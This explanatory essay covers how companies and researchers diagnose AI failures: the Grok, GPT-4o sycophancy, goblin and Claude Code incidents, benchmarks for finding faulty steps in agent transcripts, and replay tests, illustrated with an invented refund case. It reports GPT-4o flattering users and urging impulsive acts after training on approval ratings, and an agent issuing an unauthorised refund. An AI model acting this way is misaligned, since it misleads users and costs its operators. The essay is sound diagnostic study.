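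In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", a claim long associated with Holocaust denial. *France to probe Elon Musk's Grok* (Adamson, 2025) reports that the Grok account later acknowledged the error, that X offered no clarification, and that the Associated Press got accurate answers when it tested Grok. Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X. Without a published cause, the post is not evidence that the July repair failed, although it resembles the July failure in subject.

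The most recent failure was in August 2026, when some Grok users began receiving gibberish. In the Ukrainian news report *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, Сизов (2026) describes a user who asked for a PDF and got paragraphs of disconnected words. Starting a new session often helped, but not always, and journalists at TechCrunch could not reproduce the problem. The Grok account called it a rare, temporary glitch and pointed to a status page that listed every service as operational. xAI did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment. The status page may have been accurate, since a service can respond promptly to every request and still return nonsense, but in that case it did not measure whether the responses made sense.

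*Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company failed to prioritise safety while developing Grok and fired him for raising concerns. These are one side's allegations in a dispute over a dismissal. If they are true, Grok's problems had a broader contributing cause that deleting lines from its prompt would not reveal.

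### OpenAI and the flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

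OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) attributes the sycophancy of an April update to training. OpenAI refines its models by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased the sycophancy.

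Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately. If OpenAI is right, the changes caused the failure jointly, and testing them one at a time could easily have missed it. But OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model with one change left out. The rollback is good evidence that the update was responsible, but it undid every change at once, so it cannot show which ones mattered.

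OpenAI's tests of the combined model before release also failed to reveal the problem. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off in tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI weighed those impressions against the favourable results and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

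The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. A model trained to earn users' approval should do well on a test of whether users approve, so including more users would not have fixed this weakness.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and letting behaviour problems block a launch even when metrics look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and promised to announce even subtle updates.

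The prompt edit on that Sunday night was a stopgap, and OpenAI attributed the fault to something other than the prompt. A case from 2026 shows how easily a team could mistake the place where a fix helps for the source of the fault. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins far too often. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that the first lead was an optional "nerdy" personality with its own system prompt. OpenAI retired that personality in mid-March, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. A team that stopped investigating there could reasonably have blamed the personality's prompt.

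But the next model, GPT-5.5, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the nerdy personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that a reward signal in training had favoured goblins, and that GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found this out. OpenAI removed the signal for future models and added an instruction about goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* notes that the instruction appeared twice and also covered gremlins, raccoons and pigeons.

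### Anthropic and three overlapping changes

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become less capable, but they described very different symptoms. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In force | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
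| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper and faster resumption | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn |
| Prompt line limiting the length of the agent's text | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | Coding quality fell |

The deletion bug in Claude Code is the kind of failure that a transcript may not reveal. Claude Code normally resends the conversation history on each turn, including the model's earlier reasoning. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the bug removed all but the latest block of reasoning from every request. The agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools.

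A single-cause diagnosis could have misled Anthropic. The company restored the old default for reasoning effort on 7 April, but users with long-idle sessions would have kept complaining until the bug fix on 10 April, and the prompt line led to new complaints on 16 April. If Anthropic had blamed the lower reasoning effort for everything, it might have concluded from these complaints that reasoning effort had never mattered. The three problems affected different groups of users and needed separate fixes, whereas the changes in OpenAI's account were joint causes.

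Anthropic began investigating in early March, but its staff could not at first reproduce the reported problems, and the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, which ordinary testing seldom covers. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Human and automated code reviews had missed it. Finding and confirming the bug took more than a week.

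The prompt line was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the line in place for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two of the company's models. Anthropic withdrew the line in its next release.

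Of the three companies, only Anthropic published a measured effect for a suspect prompt line, a drop in evaluation scores for two models. This evidence is still weak because Anthropic did not name the evaluation or report how much its scores vary by chance, and a company that runs many evaluations should expect a small drop in some of them. Anthropic also wrote that the line caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so it may have been one of several joint causes.

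Outside evidence supports parts of this account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files. Laurenzo found that the agent had become more likely to edit code without researching it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Both findings fit the changes to reasoning. InfoQ also reports that one user found instructions about wordiness still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, and got better output with a script to counteract them. InfoQ thinks this validates Anthropic's diagnosis of the prompt line, but the script targeted five bad habits at once, so its success is weak evidence about any one of them.

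Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will also release riskier changes gradually and have more of its staff use the version that customers use.

### What the explanations leave open

The Grok and Claude Code cases are reasonable evidence that a line in a prompt can cause a failure. But identifying the line does not explain why the model responded that way, or why no check caught the result. Anthropic partly explains the model's response by noting that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems. A word limit might therefore make it worse at them.

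OpenAI and Anthropic are fairly specific about which checks missed the problems and why. xAI describes extensive testing before release, including trials of the system prompt against the range of personas found on X, but does not explain how the July update got through. Its promise of additional "observability systems and pre-release processes" is too vague for an outsider to judge.

The companies' interests also affect how credible their explanations are. OpenAI had little to gain by admitting that it launched despite its testers' doubts, so the admission is fairly credible. xAI's claim that its model was not involved protects its main product, so the claim needs stronger evidence than xAI published. Embarrassing admissions can still be incomplete. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning mainly to save money and cited shorter waits as an excuse.

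A team with one bad conversation also lacks a rough start date for the failure. All three companies had one because their failures affected a whole product, and they could compare it with a list of recent releases. The shop in the invented refund case has only a single transcript, and its flaws may have been there through months of correct refunds, so it has to begin with the conversation itself.

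## Finding the suspect turns in a transcript

An investigator with one failed conversation usually starts by reading it and marking the places where something seems to have gone wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution, the task of identifying which agent and which step caused the failure. They have studied it mostly in teams of agents, where a planner, a web browser and a programmer might work together on a research question. A support agent works alone and talks with a customer, so the published scores are only a rough guide to how well anyone would do on its transcripts, though the reading methods transfer more easily.

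### The decisive error step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. This is the most widely used definition.

Let Z(τ) be 1 if the trajectory τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t of τ. Let τ′ be the trajectory that results from replacing that action with a correct one, keeping everything before it unchanged, and letting the later steps adjust. The mistake is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest one counts as the cause.

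The rule applies the but-for test to a single step. In the invented refund case, correcting either the promise at step 5 or the refund call at step 7 would have saved the $240, so both steps are decisive and the rule selects step 5, the earlier of the two. But a strict reader might also object to step 2, where the agent asked how long the customer had had the machine instead of asking for the delivery date. If the better question would have produced the true date, the rule selects step 2 instead. The rule is exact, but its result depends on first judging which steps count as mistakes.

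The definition also covers only agents' actions. It therefore excludes the prompt line, the out-of-date record and the missing approval check, which are three of the five candidates in the refund case.

Single-cause diagnosis also has trouble with overdetermined failures. Suppose an agent converts a price wrongly at step 3 and adds the wrong delivery charge at step 6, and either error alone would make the total wrong. Correcting only one of them leaves the total wrong, so neither is decisive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that correcting an error makes the later actions correct too. Step 3 then becomes the only decisive error, and the diagnosis omits the wrong delivery charge.

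The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed transcripts. A program automatically assembled the teams of agents behind 126 of them, which have at most 10 steps each. The other 58 come from a hand-built system and have up to 130 steps each. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the transcripts. They worked from the text without rerunning anything, so each label is an opinion about what would have happened. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts' guidelines required them to choose the most serious one, although the formal definition requires the earliest. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

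### Three ways to read a transcript

Zhang and colleagues then gave the transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and tried three reading strategies:

- **Whole transcript at once.** The model reads everything, then names one agent and one step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads from the beginning, decides after each step whether it contains a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the transcript contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

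The table shows how often the answer matched the experts' label when the model did not know the correct answer to the task.

| Strategy | Right agent, automatic systems | Right agent, hand-built system | Right step, automatic systems | Right step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole transcript | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
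| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

Giving the model the whole transcript worked best for finding the agent at fault, probably because the model could compare the behaviour of all the agents. It worked badly for finding the faulty step, since models are poor at picking out one detail in a long text. Reading step by step focuses the model on each action, but it has to judge each one before seeing what it led to.

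On the automatic systems, all three strategies found the right step less often than random guessing would have. Giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the task raised the step-by-step strategy's score on these systems to 25.5%. On the longest transcripts, all three strategies scored close to zero. Many of the wrong answers were near misses, however. On the hand-built system, GPT-4o came within five steps of the labeled step 43% of the time when it read the whole transcript.

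The scores are now out of date, but one finding is still useful. When Zhang and colleagues totaled the answers across all the hand-built transcripts, every strategy had the same agent as the most frequent culprit, matching the experts' labels. An operator with hundreds of failed conversations can therefore learn something from the totals even if many individual answers are wrong. This only works if the errors are fairly random, because totals don't correct for a model that always picks the refund call.

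### Accuracy in 2026

A mistake often looks less serious than its consequences. After an agent clicks the wrong link, the error messages and failed retries are much more noticeable than the click. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues call this downstream contamination in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). In the invented refund case, the payment at step 7 is the most alarming step, but the promise at step 5 had already made it likely.

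FALAT, a diagnosis system that Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, describe, tries to trace such consequences back to their source:

1. A model reads the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps in between. It writes down what the task required and what might have gone wrong. This makes it less likely that the agents' own faulty reasoning will persuade it.
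2. The model summarises the transcript at three levels of detail and picks out suspicious steps.
3. It labels how each suspicious step relates to earlier ones. A step might build on an earlier error, introduce a new one or correct it. FALAT drops suspects whose effects never reached the outcome.
4. For up to three remaining suspects, the model judges whether correcting the step would have rescued the run. It chooses the earliest that passes and compares it with the steps on either side.

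At best, FALAT found the labelled step in 46.0% of the automatic transcripts and 29.1% of the hand-built ones, with a different underlying model for each result. On the automatic transcripts, an older system called CHIEF found it in 37.3% using the same model as FALAT. The last stage of FALAT still relies on a model's judgement, which it does not check by rerunning the agent.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues did slightly better with a small open model and no written reasoning. Their method compares the model's internal representation of each step with those of steps from other failed runs, and gives unusual steps a high score. It then passes part of each late step's score back to the earlier steps the model attended to when processing it. On the automatic transcripts, passing scores back raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%.

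Newer models given only a plain prompt have since outperformed FALAT. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several models which step was responsible for the failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the automatic transcripts and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on the hand-built ones.

| Method | Right step, automatic systems | Right step, hand-built system |
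|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o step by step, Zhang and colleagues | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| FALAT, Rafi and colleagues | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Passing scores back, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Best plain prompting, Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% | 39.3% |

The last two rows come from tests on about half of the transcripts. The percentages in the bottom row are consistent with test sets of about 63 and 28 transcripts, so a single hand-built transcript changes the score by 3.6 points. The table can't establish which recent method is best, but it shows that accuracy has risen a lot since 2025 and that the best readers still miss the labelled step about half the time, and more often in long transcripts.

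Zheng and colleagues also found that a model's internal activations may contain information missing from its answers. When prompted, one small model scored at most 14.3% on the automatic transcripts, but a simple classifier trained on its activations scored 47.6%. The classifier learned from labelled examples, so it may have partly learned where in a transcript the labelled mistakes tend to occur.

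Another approach is to make the model look at the transcript again. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* on 50 failures with long records, with a median of about 286,000 tokens (word fragments). After its first answer, the model had to open files it had not yet read and challenge its own conclusion. Over four rounds, Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.47 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Merely asking it to reconsider gave 0.48. But for GPT-5.5, both kinds of follow-up worked equally well.

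In one of these cases, an agent had to email a friend of the user and act on the reply. The model first attributed the failure to the agent giving up after about three seconds. It then found evidence that was not in the transcript. A configuration file and a console log showed that the agent had waited the full three minutes of simulated time, during which the test environment had produced nothing.

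Searching a transcript again can also make the diagnosis less accurate. On the short Who&When transcripts, four rounds of searching reduced GPT-5.5's accuracy from 51.6% to 43.7%. Raj and colleagues think that the model had already read everything, so the later rounds only pressured it to change its answer. For an eight-step conversation, another search is therefore worth running only if it can supply new information, such as the tool logs or the order's history.

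### Tools that return one step

Who&When accepts only one answer per failure. If no agent made an obvious mistake, the model is still told to "decide one single agent in your mind". The human experts had the same instruction. In the refund case, naming both the promise and the refund call would break the required format, and naming only the refund call would score zero if the label was the promise.

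Later tools have kept this restriction, so they report a single cause even when a failure has several. Rafi and colleagues define the target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would rescue the run, which allows for several causes. But their tool, FALAT, returns one step to match the benchmark's labels, and they acknowledge that it may be less precise when errors interact. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues select the single highest-scoring step, and all three benchmarks they use label one step per failure.

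Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, propose a definition that suits compound failures better. A step belongs to the set of failure-contributing steps if it meets two conditions:

- The action was wrong given the task and everything before it. It contains a hallucination, makes an erroneous tool call or fails to handle a tool's error.
- Nothing later corrected the error, and it contributed to the failure.

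Yeh and colleagues drop the requirement that correcting the step alone must make the run succeed. Their reasons are that complex failures often come from several compounding errors and that annotators cannot regenerate the rest of the trajectory after a correction.

The two kinds of set are the same for the wrong total, where both contain the currency error and the delivery charge, but they differ for the refund. Correcting one step is enough to prevent the refund failure, so the smallest set has one member, while Yeh and colleagues' set has both the promise and the refund call. Their definition is therefore better for listing suspects, and the smallest set is better for planning a repair. The weakness of their definition is that an annotator still has to judge, without a test, what "contributes to the failure". Like the definition behind Who&When, it also covers only the agents' actions.

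### What three experts marked

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) let experts mark as many steps as they liked as wrong. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, has 289 transcripts: 169 from a hand-built system, averaging 33 steps, and 120 from automatically built ones, averaging 8. The researchers hired three experts with five to more than ten years' experience in AI, after interviews and a trial task. Each expert read every transcript alone and decided for each step whether the action was wrong, why, and what the agent should have done instead. The work took about 346 hours.

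The experts often disagreed. Of the steps that anyone marked as failures:

| Marked by | Share of marked steps |
|---|---|
| All three experts | 16.2% |
| Two experts | 27.8% |
| One expert | 56.1% |

MP-Bench ranks steps by how many of the three experts marked them, from most to fewest, and omits unmarked steps. To produce a comparable ranking from a model, the researchers have it read each transcript three times, with some randomness in its output, and count its marks in the same way.

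They compare the two rankings using a standard measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). In its simplest form, nDCG divides each step's number of expert marks by log₂(position + 1), so a step counts for less the further down the model places it. It then adds up the results and divides the sum by the total for the experts' own ranking, so a perfect match scores 1.

Suppose three readers examine the refund case. All three mark the promise at step 5, two mark the refund call at step 7, and one marks the vague question at step 2. The ideal ranking totals 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.76. A model that ranks the refund call first and the promise second totals 2/1 + 3/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.39, so its score is 4.39/4.76 = 0.92.

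The results below use a version of the measure that gives extra weight to steps with high agreement and counts only the top five places.

| Model | Hand-built system | Automatic systems |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

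Every model beat the random baseline, most by a wide margin. GPT-5.1 also scored the models' explanations against the experts', giving most models between 7 and 8 out of 10, although a model acting as judge may overrate explanations that merely sound plausible.

### Whether single labels explain the low scores

From these results, In and colleagues conclude that models were never bad at failure attribution. They argue that the low scores on Who&When came from the assumption that every failure has one correct label.

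If Who&When's experts were unsure about up to 30% of their labels, some of the answers it counts as wrong must be reasonable. But MP-Bench differs from Who&When in too many ways to show how much this matters. On MP-Bench, models must find every wrong action instead of one decisive step, and they get partial credit instead of needing an exact match. MP-Bench also tests newer models on different transcripts. In and colleagues did not run these models on Who&When or GPT-4o on MP-Bench.

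Better models explain at least part of the difference. Zheng and colleagues kept the single labels and the exact-match scoring, but recent models reached about 50% on the automatic transcripts. A fairer test of the claim would score one model's answers on one set of transcripts both ways.

The disagreement among the experts is also harder to interpret than it looks, because it could have at least three sources.

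Many failures may have several causes, but the 56.1% figure is not direct evidence of this. The experts could mark every wrong step, so they didn't have to choose between causes. An expert who left a step unmarked either thought the action was acceptable or overlooked it.

Experts also have different ideas of a correct run. In and colleagues describe a task where one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another is happy for them to start by writing code. Support teams have similar disagreements. One manager may think an agent should always ask for a delivery date, while another thinks customers would find that tedious.

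The last explanation is simple error. The experts spent about 31 minutes on each hand-built transcript, or under a minute per step, and the guidelines told them to mark every repetition of a mistake, so they would likely have missed some. In and colleagues could have estimated how often this happened by showing each expert the steps that only another expert had marked, along with that expert's reason. If the first expert then agreed, the omission was probably an oversight. The researchers could also have asked an expert to mark the same transcript twice.

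They report that repeated readings by one model also disagree, and they treat this as further evidence that failures are ambiguous. This evidence is weak because they had set the model to vary its answers at random.

High agreement does not prove that a step mattered, either. Under the guidelines, the experts judged whether each action was correct, not whether it changed the outcome. All three may mark an error that the agents corrected two steps later, while an early, inconspicuous step that only one expert marked may be where the failure began. In and colleagues suggest giving steps with few marks a lower priority, which is sensible as long as those steps are still reviewed.

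### Making a list of suspects

A team can get more from a transcript by collecting several independent readings and keeping all the answers, ideally from different models and a person or two who know the policy. In and colleagues tested combinations of one reading each from three models. The best combination scored 0.50 on the hand-built system, compared with 0.44 for three readings by the best single model, and 0.82 compared with 0.79 on the automatic systems. Different models also disagreed with each other more than one model disagreed with itself, so a second model is more likely to notice something new than the first model is on another reading.

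Teams should merge the lists from their readings instead of voting on a winner. When Raj and colleagues took a majority vote over four readings by Opus 4.8 on TRAIL, a benchmark that asks for every error in a long record, the score fell from 0.48 to 0.43. A panel of four different models also scored 0.43. Voting probably lowers the score because it discards any error that only one reader found, whereas MP-Bench's ranking keeps that error lower in the list.

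A few details of the request make a difference:

- Tell each reader what the correct outcome would have been. In the refund case, this is that the shop should not pay without a confirmed delivery date inside the 30 days.
- Ask for every step that was wrong and that nothing later corrected, with a quotation, a reason and a better action. Let the reader answer that there were none.
- Include tool results, the system prompt and missing safeguards, because a reader who considers only the agent's actions can't report an old record.
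- Start each reading in a new session, so that no reader sees another's answer.
- For each late suspect, ask which earlier step it relied on.

For the invented refund, the suspects ranked by the three readers' marks are the promise, the refund call and the vague question. The broader request should add the out-of-date record, the prompt line and the missing approval check. The shop can use the number of marks to choose which suspect to examine first, but not as the probability that a suspect caused the failure. Several readers may mark the refund call simply because that is where the money left the shop. Scores derived from a model's training might add evidence, but the most direct check is to rerun the conversation with one suspect changed.

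## Testing a suspected cause by replaying the conversation

A replay runs a recorded conversation again from a chosen point, with or without a change. An agent can do better on a second attempt by chance, so a team has to compare edited replays with unedited ones.

### The procedure

In the invented refund case, the shop might test the prompt line "When in doubt, favour the customer" as follows:

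1. Define the failure before running anything. Here it is any call to the refund tool for this order, which a program can check.
2. Restore the agent's situation just before step 5: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the first four steps, and the same model and settings. Replace the live refund tool with a simulated one.
3. Let the agent continue 100 times with nothing changed, sending the customer's recorded "go ahead" when her turn comes.
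4. Delete the prompt line, restore everything else, and run another 100 replays.
5. Compare the two failure rates.

Testing a suspected cause requires changing the suspected part of the conversation and letting the agent continue from there. The experiments in *When Failures Propagate* (2026) replace a piece of evidence partway through a document search and then resume the agent, because an edited transcript alone cannot show whether the agent would have repeated the error or recovered from it.

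Suppose the agent wrongly pays in 60 of the 100 unedited replays and in 30 of the 100 without the line. These numbers are invented, like the case. The difference is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, and its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.30 × 0.70/100) ≈ 0.067.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.17 to 0.43. It excludes zero, so the line very probably contributed to the failure.

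With 10 replays of each kind and the same rates, the interval would run from about −0.12 to 0.72. The formula is rough for such small samples, but more accurate methods also give intervals that include zero, so the shop could not rule out that the line had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 60% to 30%, it would need about 40 replays of each kind.

The test supports only the first of the three claims about the prompt, that it contributed. The agent still pays in 30 replays without the line, so the line cannot be the whole explanation. The rates also describe only this one conversation, so the shop can't use them to estimate how many of its customers receive wrong refunds.

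### Why one passing rerun proves little

A team in a hurry may rerun the conversation only once after editing the prompt. In the invented case, the conversation would pass 40% of the time after an edit that does nothing and 70% of the time after deleting the line. If the team had thought the deletion was equally likely to raise the pass rate to 70% or leave it at 40%, one pass should raise its confidence that the deletion helps only from 50% to 64%.

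Agents do vary this much on some tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, two models had the same best score of 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task, but one of them could not reproduce it reliably. A third model scored 0.10 on all three runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that, across 60,000 runs of coding agents, a model's overall success rate shifted by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run of each task the researchers counted. The runs usually diverged early, often within the first few percent of the text, and small differences grew into different strategies.

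A single rerun is more informative when the failure is stable. If an agent failed in all 100 unedited replays, one success after an edit would be good evidence that the edit helped. The team can't know whether the failure is stable until it has run the unedited replays.

### Five kinds of change

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes open-source software that runs these tests and supports five kinds of change. The examples below apply these changes to the invented refund.

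| Change | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw a step | Let the agent write step 5 again | How much the outcome depends on chance from here on |
| Force an action | Make the agent ask for the delivery date at step 5 | Whether a better decision would have prevented the refund |
| Replace a tool result | Return a record showing delivery 41 days ago | Whether the old record mattered |
| Edit the prompt or history | Delete "When in doubt, favour the customer" | Whether that text mattered |
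| Swap the model | Let another model take over from step 5 | Whether the failure depends on this model |

A redraw is an unedited replay from that step, so it provides the baseline for the other four. xAI's account of the Grok failure does not include a comparison with a different model.

An edit to the history can also change the speaker but keep the words. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues on wrong claims in maths and logic problems. Models explicitly corrected the same wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the researchers moved it from the model's own reasoning to a user, a tool or a memory. If support agents behave similarly, the agent is less likely to take back "you qualify for a full refund" at step 7 because it wrote the sentence itself.

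### The last chance to rescue a run

Shah's software can also search for the step that mattered most. It keeps everything before a step unchanged, resamples that step, lets the agent continue many times, and measures how far the failure rate falls below 1, the rate assigned to the original failed run. In the invented case, the failure rate after resampling step 5 is 0.60, so the effect of that step is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The software gives a confidence interval for each effect.

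The step with the largest effect is not always the one to blame, because redrawing a step also redraws everything after it. Suppose the agent's vague question at step 2 made no difference. Redrawing it would still prevent some refunds, since the agent would get another try at step 5. Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose interval excludes zero and calls it the point of commitment, the last point at which a new decision could still prevent the failure. If redrawing step 7 leads to a refund every time, because the promise is already in the input, the point of commitment is step 5.

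Shah's rule is almost the reverse of the Who&When rule, which selects the earliest decisive mistake. It is useful for deciding where a safeguard could still have prevented the failure, but less useful for finding out what went wrong first. Its result also depends on the number of replays. If redrawing step 7 rescued 2% of runs, 20 replays would probably miss the effect, while 2,000 would detect it and move the point of commitment to step 7.

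Redrawing also misses causes that are present from the start. If the prompt led the agent to promise a refund every time, redrawing any step would change nothing, so no step would be identified as the cause. *Before the Fall* describes a method that detects this case by comparing the failure rate from a point in the run with the rate from the beginning. The researchers tried it on 25 failed runs from a set of tasks that included refunds and orders. In 13 they found a point partway through where failure became likely, and in 5 the agent was already likely to fail at the start. The other 7 were too unstable under replay to classify. The researchers recommend reporting that uncertainty instead of assigning every failure a root cause.

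Shah tested the single-step method on an artificial three-step process whose middle step decided the outcome, and the method correctly identified that step. This is a sensible check on the calculation, but it provides little evidence of accuracy on real conversations because the artificial process has no prompt, customer or tools.

### What counts as proof

Three other systems test their diagnoses rather than only reading a transcript. They differ in what they change and how much evidence they require.

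*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces individual steps in a single agent's failed run. A language model writes three small corrections for each step, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them makes the run succeed. If several work, CausalFlow keeps the smallest edit. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs.

Many of those successes are predictions. CausalFlow reruns programming tasks, but for web search and medical browsing a language model predicts whether the corrected run would have succeeded. The researchers checked 30 repairs from each of these two benchmarks by hand and estimated the precision at 91% and 86%, respectively. More seriously, the model writing the corrections saw the right answer to the task. It had instructions not to use the answer directly, but withholding it lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on web search and 6 on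 medical browsing. A correction that hints at the answer could make a run succeed from almost any step, so steps that didn't cause the failure would look responsible.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, work with teams of agents and edit the plans or instructions that a coordinating agent gives to the others. They run each edited version three times and sort the results as follows:

- **Validated:** at least two runs succeed.
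- **Partially validated:** fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents carry out the edit and make clear progress.
- **Refuted:** the agents carry out the edit in at least two runs and make little or no progress.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else, often because the agents did not do what the edit asked.

On three sets of research questions, between 29% and 67% of the tests were inconclusive. In one test, the edit told a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool to do this and scrolled down one page, so the test couldn't show whether the diagnosis was right. After the researchers gave the agent a scrolling tool and better handling of PDFs, DoVer could solve three of the inconclusive cases.

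Operators should keep a separate category for replays in which the agent ignores the change being tested. If the shop adds "check the delivery date" to its prompt and the agent ignores the instruction, another refund is not evidence that the missing date was unimportant. Operators should also be careful with the verdict "refuted", because a real cause would get it if another cause was enough to produce the failure.

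*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses a faulty step, then replays the run with a repair written for that diagnosis. If the outcome changes, it uses the difference between the failed and repaired runs to refine the diagnosis. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the repair is a message inserted into the recorded conversation. REFLECT also has two good controls. If a placebo message works as well as the repair, the agent may have benefited only from being interrupted. If the repair works equally well when inserted at the wrong step, the test has not located the fault. However, the main replays ran at temperature 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, while the controls ran at 0.2, so some of the difference between their results could come from the setting.

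A standard of proof should make it hard for a useless edit to pass. In its replay study of coding agents, *VERSE* (2026) counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. The table shows how often an edit that does nothing would pass under various rules, assuming runs succeed or fail independently.

| Rule | If 60% of unedited replays fail | If 90% fail |
|---|---|---|
| One passing rerun | 40% | 10% |
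| At least one success in three (CausalFlow) | 78% | 27% |
| At least two successes in three (DoVer) | 35% | 3% |
| Two successes out of two (VERSE) | 16% | 1% |

The CausalFlow figures would not apply to its programming tasks, where rerunning the same code gives the same result. But for an agent as erratic as the one in the refund case, requiring one success in three tries is a weaker test than a single rerun. DoVer's rule is reasonable for agents that nearly always fail but poor for agents that fail about half the time. Ma and colleagues compare their edited runs with the original failure, so some of the 18% to 28% of runs they rescued on these questions may have succeeded by chance.

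### Why long conversations are harder to replay

An agent's results vary more when the user reveals a task gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. For example, one maths problem became an opening question about when Jay would be ready for a snowball fight, followed by separate messages about how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers ran each task ten times on 15 models, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

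Models performed 39% worse on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When all the pieces came in one message, the models scored 95% as well as with the original instruction, so lost or garbled information does not explain the drop.

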